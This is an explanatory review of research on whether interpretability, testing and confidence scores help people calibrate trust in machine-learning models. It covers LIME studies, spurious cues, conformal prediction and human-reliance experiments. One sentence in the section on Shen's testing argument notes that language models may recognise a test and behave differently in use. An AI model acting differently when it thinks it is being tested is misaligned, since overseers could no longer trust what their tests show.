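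For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, which limits what it can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No choice of patches could explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

They also explain a Google image classifier's prediction that an acoustic guitar was electric. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the researchers say this increases trust in the classifier, even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That may be a fair judgement about the model as a whole, but a user deciding whether to accept this particular answer would be worse off for trusting it more.

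### The tests of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on simulated users, using reviews of books and DVDs. They began with classifiers simple enough that the researchers knew which words, at most ten, had driven each prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. They then labelled a random quarter of all the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words would change it. Simulated users who relied on LIME's explanations distinguished trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions better than those who relied on any of three alternative methods.

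The last simulation was about choosing between models. The researchers added ten artificial words that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the final test data. They trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, too little to show which was better, but whose test accuracy differed by at least five. A simulated user looked at explanations, marked any artificial words as untrustworthy and chose the classifier that relied on them less. This user picked the better classifier more often with LIME than with a simpler method.

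These are good tests of whether LIME's explanations are faithful, but they provide little evidence about people. The simulated user always knows which words are bad and always acts on that knowledge, so the tests assume the last two steps of the argument.

The first experiment with human participants used newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, which contained a naturally occurring spurious cue. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another after removing many such words by hand, then tested both on 819 new web pages about each subject.

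| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the original test. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion both classifiers' explanations side by side, six words for each of six posts, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. They ran four versions of the experiment, each with 100 workers. In every version, most workers chose the better classifier, and they did best when LIME supplied the explanations and an algorithm picked a varied set of posts.

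In a further experiment, workers deleted words they thought the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it. Its accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds, although the workers did not know the pages existed. Each worker spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round. This is probably the paper's most practical result, but it concerns repairing a model rather than knowing when to rely on one.

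In a well-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

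| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell, as predicted, but only seven fewer students trusted the classifier at the end. All of them saw the pictures twice, and no control group looked again without explanations, so part of the change may be due to the second look or to the hint that comes with being asked the same question again. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations improved their calibration or would have lowered their trust in any model.

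The crowd-worker experiment has a similar gap, since no group judged the two newsgroup classifiers without explanations. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues recommend randomly assigning some participants to do the same task with the model's output but no explanation. Any difference between the groups is then evidence of what the explanation added.

The husky flaw was also planted. Snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf, and 12 of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. Later accounts sometimes omit that the flaw was planted. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, write that Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to reveal the classifier's reliance on snow, as if it had been a discovery. Biecek and Samek's other example is better evidence that explanations can reveal flaws that nobody planted. In 2019 researchers found that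 an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs.

### Cues that nobody suspected

A person using a model in a hospital or a bank usually does not know whether it relies on a spurious cue, or which one. The argument is most useful in this situation, because a person who already suspects a cue can test for it directly.

People do not always reject a model even when an explanation shows them the cue it relies on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted empty pictures of sky and bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy. Fifteen explanation methods, including LIME, produced heat maps of the parts of each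 image that mattered most, and these maps emphasised the background.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. Participants saw heat maps from three methods. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rated a model trained on mislabelled pictures lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mainly by its visibly wrong answers.

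All of these people could see the cue in the explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. Its motivating example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

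The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding one of three cues to images from a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

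The researchers tested three families of explanation, and each depends on the user's having the right suspicion:

- Heat maps could reveal the tag, but only if the user looked at an image that contained it. They did poorly on the blur even then. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it.
- A concept method called TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag when the user tested for tags. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, looked much the same for normal and spurious models.
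- Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. A user would have to choose an X-ray with a tag, then notice that the top-ranked images had tags too.

On X-rays without the tag, heat maps from spurious and normal models were often only weakly similar, so the heat maps did reflect the flaw to some extent. But an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

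The same paper reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The experiment has the control group that the LIME studies lack. The researchers warned some participants but not others about possible spurious cues. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
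|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the spurious model, and that only the concept method did so for those who had been warned. Even without a warning, though, the spurious model's median rating fell from 4 with no explanation to 3 with any of the three types. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so people became less sure of the model but did not reject it, as they should have. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating by just as much, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general and no better at telling the models apart.

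Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of model had produced an explanation, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen. Guessing would score 50 per cent. With heat maps, the classifier scored 72 to 83 per cent on one dataset and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. It did better than chance even on images that did not contain the cue and came from unrelated classes, where the researchers could see nothing in the heat maps to show which kind of model had produced them.

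This result restores support for the claim that an explanation can contain evidence of a hidden flaw, at least for simple images. It gives less support to the argument about trust, which depends on a person recognising bad reasoning. The classifier that detected the flaw had also learned from explanations of many models with the same cue, so the cue was not really unknown to it. Someone with a new model and an unsuspected flaw would not have those explanations to learn from.

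More recent methods try to reduce the user's guesswork. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images, and report that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heat maps miss. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect explanations of many sound recordings and look for recurring elements. In one case, a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. A person then only has to judge whether each element is a legitimate reason, which is much easier than thinking of the element unprompted. But the researchers controlled which spurious correlations were in their data, so this too is a test on known flaws.

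*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers and adds a check on the model's behaviour. For the word "Posting", the check would take posts about Christianity that contain the word and see whether the model labels them atheist more often than it does when the word is absent. If so, the method then generates altered texts to test whether the word causes the prediction. The evidence against the model now comes from its outputs, so explaining the model is not very different from testing it.

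### The argument as an official aim

Davis and colleagues trace the link between explanation and trust to work on recommender systems in the 2000s, when researchers wanted the public to accept their products and one paper discussed the design of "trust-inducing interfaces". They credit DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, with popularising the phrase "appropriate trust" when it announced its explainable AI programme in August 2016. According to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, future soldiers would need explainable AI to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

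The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) followed by proposing four principles. The first three are that an AI system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that users should be able to understand these explanations, and that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The second and third come close to the first of Jacovi and colleagues' conditions for intrinsic trust. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. A system could meet this principle by declining to answer otherwise, even if the user understood nothing about how it works.

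The European Union has written this aim into law, though the duties do not apply yet. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard or override its output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

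## Can testing and confidence scores show when to trust a model without opening it?

A developer could meet NIST's fourth principle, on knowledge limits, by testing a model without looking inside it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both.

Shen points out that people already trust machines they do not understand. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device. But the engineers who built these devices understood them, so the examples show only that users can do without understanding, which is compatible with the argument for interpretability. Pacemaker patients can also check the device against their pulse, while a doctor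 who uses a model to predict whether a patient will be alive in five years has to wait five years for the same kind of feedback.

### What people can learn by running a model

Shen ranks people's access to a model on a ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the person can do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they do not know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Run it in a limited way | What kind of input it takes and what comes out |
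| 2 | Run it at will, without seeing inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Run it at will and see inside | What it has learned and how it reaches its outputs |

In Shen's account, a contract consists of tasks, a distribution of cases and a standard for success. Someone with level 2 access can run the model on any of these tasks and cases, which is enough to judge whether it will meet the standard. Level 3 adds only insight into the model's workings, so that insight is not necessary for this judgement. Shen thinks it is usually not sufficient either. A person can judge a simple model by reading it, but programmers still test complicated software after reading the code carefully, and researchers still run randomised trials of drugs backed by good theory.

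Testers collect what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each pairing a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the model behaves. For example, a tester might rotate a training image, see the classifier mislabel it, and conclude that it will misclassify other rotated images. Some certificates come from a model's design. If a network's architecture ignores the order of its inputs, a developer can conclude without running it that shuffling the inputs will not change the output. Shen counts interpretability findings as certificates too, so in this account they matter only for what they imply about behaviour.

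People can draw unsupported conclusions from good test results. Developers of early medical models, for example, often saw a model do well on one hospital's patients and concluded that it would do well at another hospital.

Shen defines a model's contractual trustworthiness as the probability, in the judgement of the person assessing it, that it will keep the contract, given the certificates available. In slightly simplified notation this is

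$$P\big(S(f, T, D) = 1 \mid B\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $T$ the tasks in the contract, $D$ the distribution of cases it covers, and $B$ the certificates. $S$ equals 1 if the model's performance meets the contract's standard and 0 if it does not. (Trustworthiness in Lee and See's sense is the ability itself, and Shen's probability is somebody's estimate of it.) Suppose the invoice clerk wants a model that will be right on at least 90 per cent of next month's invoices. Given its record of 760 out of 800, the probability is high for familiar suppliers. Given 120 out of 200, it is close to zero for new ones. Both judgements assume that next month's invoices will resemble those in the record.

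### When nobody can sample the cases that matter

People with Level 2 access can run the model on any input, but they still need the inputs that matter and the right answers. Shen calls the problem "estimation" when testers can draw plenty of cases from the contract's distribution, and "inference" when they cannot and have to reason from other evidence.

Shen recommends estimation wherever possible, but it can take a lot of data when errors are rare. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ random cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 cases without an error.

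Shen grants that looking inside a model has advantages for inference. It saves data, because a person who understands a model can think up realistic inputs that would break it instead of collecting them. It also helps when the contract is vague, since someone may see that a model is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

The claim that interpretability is unnecessary is therefore secure only where a model's reliability can be estimated, and the argument for interpretability was mostly about cases where it can't. An engineer with level 2 access could have run the arthritis model on knee X-rays with and without the hospital's tag, but only if they had already thought the tag might matter. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that most explanations also depend on the user thinking of the right feature to check. Shen's claim also assumes that a model behaves the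 same way in tests as in use, which is less certain for language models that can recognise a test.

### The case for reliable but opaque methods

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) considers the objection that the most powerful machine-learning methods gain accuracy but give up access to "the knowledge within the machine". Critics want a system to justify its recommendations by the causal relationships in its field and the principles experts apply to them. London replies that doctors often cannot do this themselves. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and check its accuracy.

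*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of what doctors need to know to work with AI, describes the usual analogy with aspirin, which doctors used successfully as a painkiller before anyone understood how it worked. In a related argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021, the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in believing a model's results because the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. They also argued that reliability alone does not settle what a doctor should do with a result.

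London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals overestimate their own predictive ability and undervalue statistical methods. This weakens the case for rejecting an opaque model, because the alternative is a doctor's judgement, which may be less accurate and is not fully transparent either.

The comparison with drugs is a good guide to the evidence doctors should ask for. One participant in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, would trust an algorithm as they would a new heart drug, after a good randomised trial. But unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same in every hospital, a model may depend on a scanner setting or a tag in the corner of an X-ray, which the designers of a trial might never think to vary. London's defence also requires someone to verify the model's accuracy,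 so it does not support using a model that developers have tested only on their own hospital's patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. They say this preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, since a model helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. They also think the preference may be justified, because a model's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. The paper is a reply to writers who say that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice" because it could reduce accuracy.

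The point about adoption is a weak argument for calibrated trust, since a polished interface also gets people to use a model. The point about interpretation is stronger. Bansal and colleagues showed that the more accurate model is not always the better one for a person to work with, and an interpretable model could make up for some lost accuracy if it helped doctors see when to overrule it. Whether it does help them has to be tested.

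### What a confidence score has to get right

Most classifiers output a probability with each answer, which might help a user decide how far to rely on that answer. A model has good probability calibration if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right.

The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

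$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 80 are right, the gap is 0.10. If it also gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and 60 are right, the gap for those answers is zero and the ECE over all 200 is 0.05.

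A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on some kinds of case. If the model that read 1,000 scans in the earlier example gave 90 per cent confidence to every reading, its ECE would be zero, although it was right on only 58 per cent of the unusual scans. Researchers who want to rule this out ask for multicalibration, which means calibration within many subgroups as well as overall.

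A calibrated score can also be useless for telling cases apart. The invoice model is right on 88 per cent of all invoices, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every verdict 88 per cent confidence. The table compares this score with two others and includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower Brier score is better.

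| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | Errors among its 800 most confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% for every invoice | 0 | 0.106 | about 96 |
| 95% for familiar suppliers, 60% for new | 0 | 0.086 | 40 |
| 99% for familiar suppliers, 80% for new | 0.072 | 0.095 | 40 |

The overconfident score in the last row ranks the invoices correctly, so a clerk could still use it to choose which ones to check first. But its numbers would mislead a clerk who took them literally. At the earlier costs of 2 for a phone call and 50 for a mistake, a call is worth making when confidence is below 96 per cent. A clerk who saw 99 per cent for the 800 familiar suppliers would phone none of them and lose 2,000 on 40 mistakes, when calling them all would have cost 1,600.

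Developers can correct a model's confidence scores with a few hundred labelled cases, for example by learning that the model is right about 95 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that rescaling the scores without changing the order of the cases does not change how well they separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On image classifiers, a standard rescaling method reduced the ECE but improved this separation little. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, improved it most.

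The right threshold still depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as it did for the clerk's phone calls. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) consider computer security alerts, treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm. An analyst should then investigate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 per cent) of being an attack. In their simulation, analysts who used a 70 per cent threshold missed many more attacks.

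### Declining to answer

A developer can build the line into the system, as in Chow's rule, so that it passes cases below a confidence threshold to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

$$R(\tau) = \Pr\left[\hat{y}(x) \neq y \mid s(x) \geq \tau\right]$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer to case $x$, $y$ is the right answer, $s(x)$ is the model's confidence and $\tau$ is the threshold. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. If the invoice model answers everything, its risk is 12 per cent at full coverage. If it answers only for familiar suppliers, its risk is 5 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. With the same 88 per cent confidence for every invoice, it could lower its coverage only by dropping cases at random, and the risk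 would stay at 12 per cent.

A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the invoice model could answer 880 cases without an error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real models fall below this ideal. Part of the shortfall comes from cases where the input doesn't determine the answer, as may be true of the 40 familiar invoices that the model got wrong.

Developers can also attach a guarantee to the threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence thresholds for image classifiers, describes Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for choosing a threshold that keeps the selective risk below a stated limit with high probability. The limit has to allow for chance in the sample. If a model answers 800 labelled cases and gets 40 wrong, the observed risk is 5 per cent, but developers can only be 95 per cent confident that the true risk is below about 6.5 per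 cent.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

1. Set aside 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
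3. Sort the scores and find the 900th lowest.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be no higher than that.

Suppose the 900th score is 0.85. The set for a new photograph of a skin lesion then includes every condition the model gives a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model gives 70 per cent to an ordinary mole, 20 per cent to melanoma and the rest to other conditions, the set contains the mole and the melanoma.

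The new case's true label also has a score, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 900, which puts the true label in the set. In symbols, for a set $C(x)$ and an allowed error rate $\alpha$,

$$\Pr\left[y \in C(x)\right] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives larger sets. The reasoning depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case was equally likely to come at any point among the earlier ones. In practice, the labelled cases and the new ones have to come from the same distribution.

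Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, warn that the guarantee holds on average across cases, not for any particular patient or group. In their invented example, a method that meets a 90 per cent target covers 92 per cent of white patients, who make up most of the data, but only 62 per cent of black patients. In their experiment with seven skin conditions, the prediction sets met the target overall, but they included the right answer more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

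The guarantee can also be uninformative when there are only two possible answers. A system could meet a 90 per cent target by answering "benign or malignant" for nine patients in ten and giving a single, wrong answer for the tenth.

### What happens when the data change

These tools depend on the same assumption as test accuracy because their calibration data come from the past, and often from somewhere else. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The conformal sets met their coverage target on images from the same source but fell short on images from two other clinics. A change in the proportion of tumour images was also enough to break the guarantee. Coverage recovered when the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics.

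Rabanser and Papernot found that selective prediction also gets worse as images are corrupted more severely, with a classifier's results falling further below the ideal. The classifier was confident about more of its errors, so declining low-confidence cases removed fewer of them.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5 per cent of the 400 patients had the disease. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7 per cent of whom had it. With recalibration applied where it helped, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00 to 0.02 on the Indian test data and 0.68 to 0.76 on the Boston data. The share of conformal sets that contained the right answer fell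 from 80 to 98 per cent in India to 21 to 25 per cent in Boston, against a target of 90 per cent.

This was a deliberately harsh test on few patients. The Boston records lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. Moving the models to a more similar setting would probably harm their performance less. But the outputs gave little sign of the failure. One model gave a single answer for 99 per cent of the Boston patients, which looks like near-certainty, yet its prediction sets contained the right answer for only a quarter of them.

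Researchers are trying to make these methods more reliable when conditions change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to correct for the change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions made by language models, aims to keep selective risk under a limit using a batch of labelled cases after each change. Without such data, a user cannot directly check whether the old guarantee still holds.

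### How well do language models state their confidence?

A user can ask a language model for an answer and the probability that it is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 for both. On average, the models reported 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests, such as logic questions from the US law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

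To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probability from US life tables. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability was 9.6 per cent. Models trained to reason at length before answering made only slightly better guesses than the others (54.2 per cent against 52.8), but their calibration error was much lower (0.037 against 0.150). Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate even though only one gives useful confidence figures.

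The confidence scores of newer models vary widely in quality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random with 25 per cent confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated and give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who could search the internet. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as the Pro, had the worst, at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures do not measure calibration alone.

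The models are much worse at predicting their success on problems that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model gave the other 87 an average probability of success of 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50 per cent every time.

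The probabilities still rank the problems usefully. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75 per cent, and five of the remaining 70. A mathematician could use the scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve. But the evidence for the ranking is weak, because there were only nine successes and some of them shared a proof method. The study probably also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, since choosing problems that a model rates as solvable tends to select those with inflated probabilities.

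### Counting errors and finding out where to count

Users can measure how often a model errs by testing it, but not from an explanation of how it works. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the photographs. Someone who learns this from a feature analysis can predict that the model will tend to miss sauce without a spoon and detect sauce where there is only a spoon. To find out how much this matters, they still have to count such photographs in the data the model will be used on. But a tester who did not know about the spoons would have had little reason to group the photographs by whether they contained one.

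Shen accepts that explanations are better at showing that a model is bad than that it is good, and wants models tested before anyone concludes they will perform well. An explanation may also be wrong, so users must decide whether to trust it as well as the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can still improve a doctor's understanding of what a system does.

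Confidence scores, like explanations, can be wrong, but they are much easier to check. A tester only needs to compare the scores with the outcomes, while checking an explanation requires knowing what the model computes. Researchers have separately run experiments on whether people use either kind of information well.

The two routes can also work together, with an explanation indicating which statistical guarantees are likely to fail. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order, on data from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated conformal prediction sets to 90 per cent coverage on data from the months when COVID-19 arrived, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by only 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for distribution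 shift found a change in all eight tasks but could not show which guarantees would collapse.

The best predictor of lost coverage could be calculated from the models themselves, before any later data arrived. Lee used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its input features, to measure the share of total importance that came from the most important feature. Models that depended more on one feature tended to lose more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The measure also gave false alarms. One model had 42.6 per cent of its importance in one feature but lost almost no coverage.

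Eight tasks is a small sample, but Lee found a similar correlation across 16 tasks from nine fields. These models were all gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43), so a hospital using a neural network to read scans could not rely on this warning and would still need its own labelled scans.

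## Do people rely on models more appropriately when they can see the reasoning?

If interpretability helps people calibrate their trust, those who see how a model reaches its answers should follow it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice from the same model with and without an explanation of its reasoning, then counting how often they follow correct and incorrect advice. Most of the early experiments found little or no benefit and some found harm, but later ones have identified conditions where explanations help.

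### Pricing apartments with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is one of the earliest and largest tests. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which gave each feature of an apartment a fixed weight. In the first, 1,250 workers priced apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group could see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the other half saw only its predictions. The two models made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from what was on the screen.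 A further group worked without a model.

For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

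People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights made worse estimates of the true price, and people with no model did better than either group.

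People who saw the simple model's weights also said they were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, gave the same results, except that it did not reproduce the difference in stated confidence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, since someone busy with the weights might not notice that the apartment was odd. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind. People who could see the weights predicted the model's inflated price quite accurately, then made their own estimates with that figure in mind. People with the black box guessed that the model's price would be lower than it was, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout,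 and the low guess helped their own estimates.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates. Their weight of advice, or how far they moved their estimates towards the model's, was about the same for the simple transparent model and the complex black box. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at catching its mistakes.

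In the fourth experiment, 800 people made their estimates without first guessing the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. People who saw the weights still did worse on the strange apartments, so overload probably explains at least part of the harm. Some participants saw a red message warning them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

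Early estimates and warnings therefore removed the harm transparency had caused, but did not make it helpful. The participants were lay people who were paid the same however well they did, and the linear model covered only one neighbourhood, so the result might not hold for estate agents with money at stake. But the model only multiplied two numbers by two weights, and few models are easier to understand.

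### Confidence scores compared with explanations

A confidence score gives people much less to read than an explanation does. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Participants gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, the number of times out of ten that the AI was right on similar individuals.

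People switched to the AI's answer much more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80 per cent, but without the confidence score they switched about equally often however confident it was. Showing the score had the same effect when people had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing the AI's answer. The scores calibrated people's reliance on the AI but did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants averaged 65 per cent accuracy on their own and the AI averaged 75 per cent. The AI was also more accurate at every level of confidence, so participants had nothing to gain from knowing which cases had low scores.

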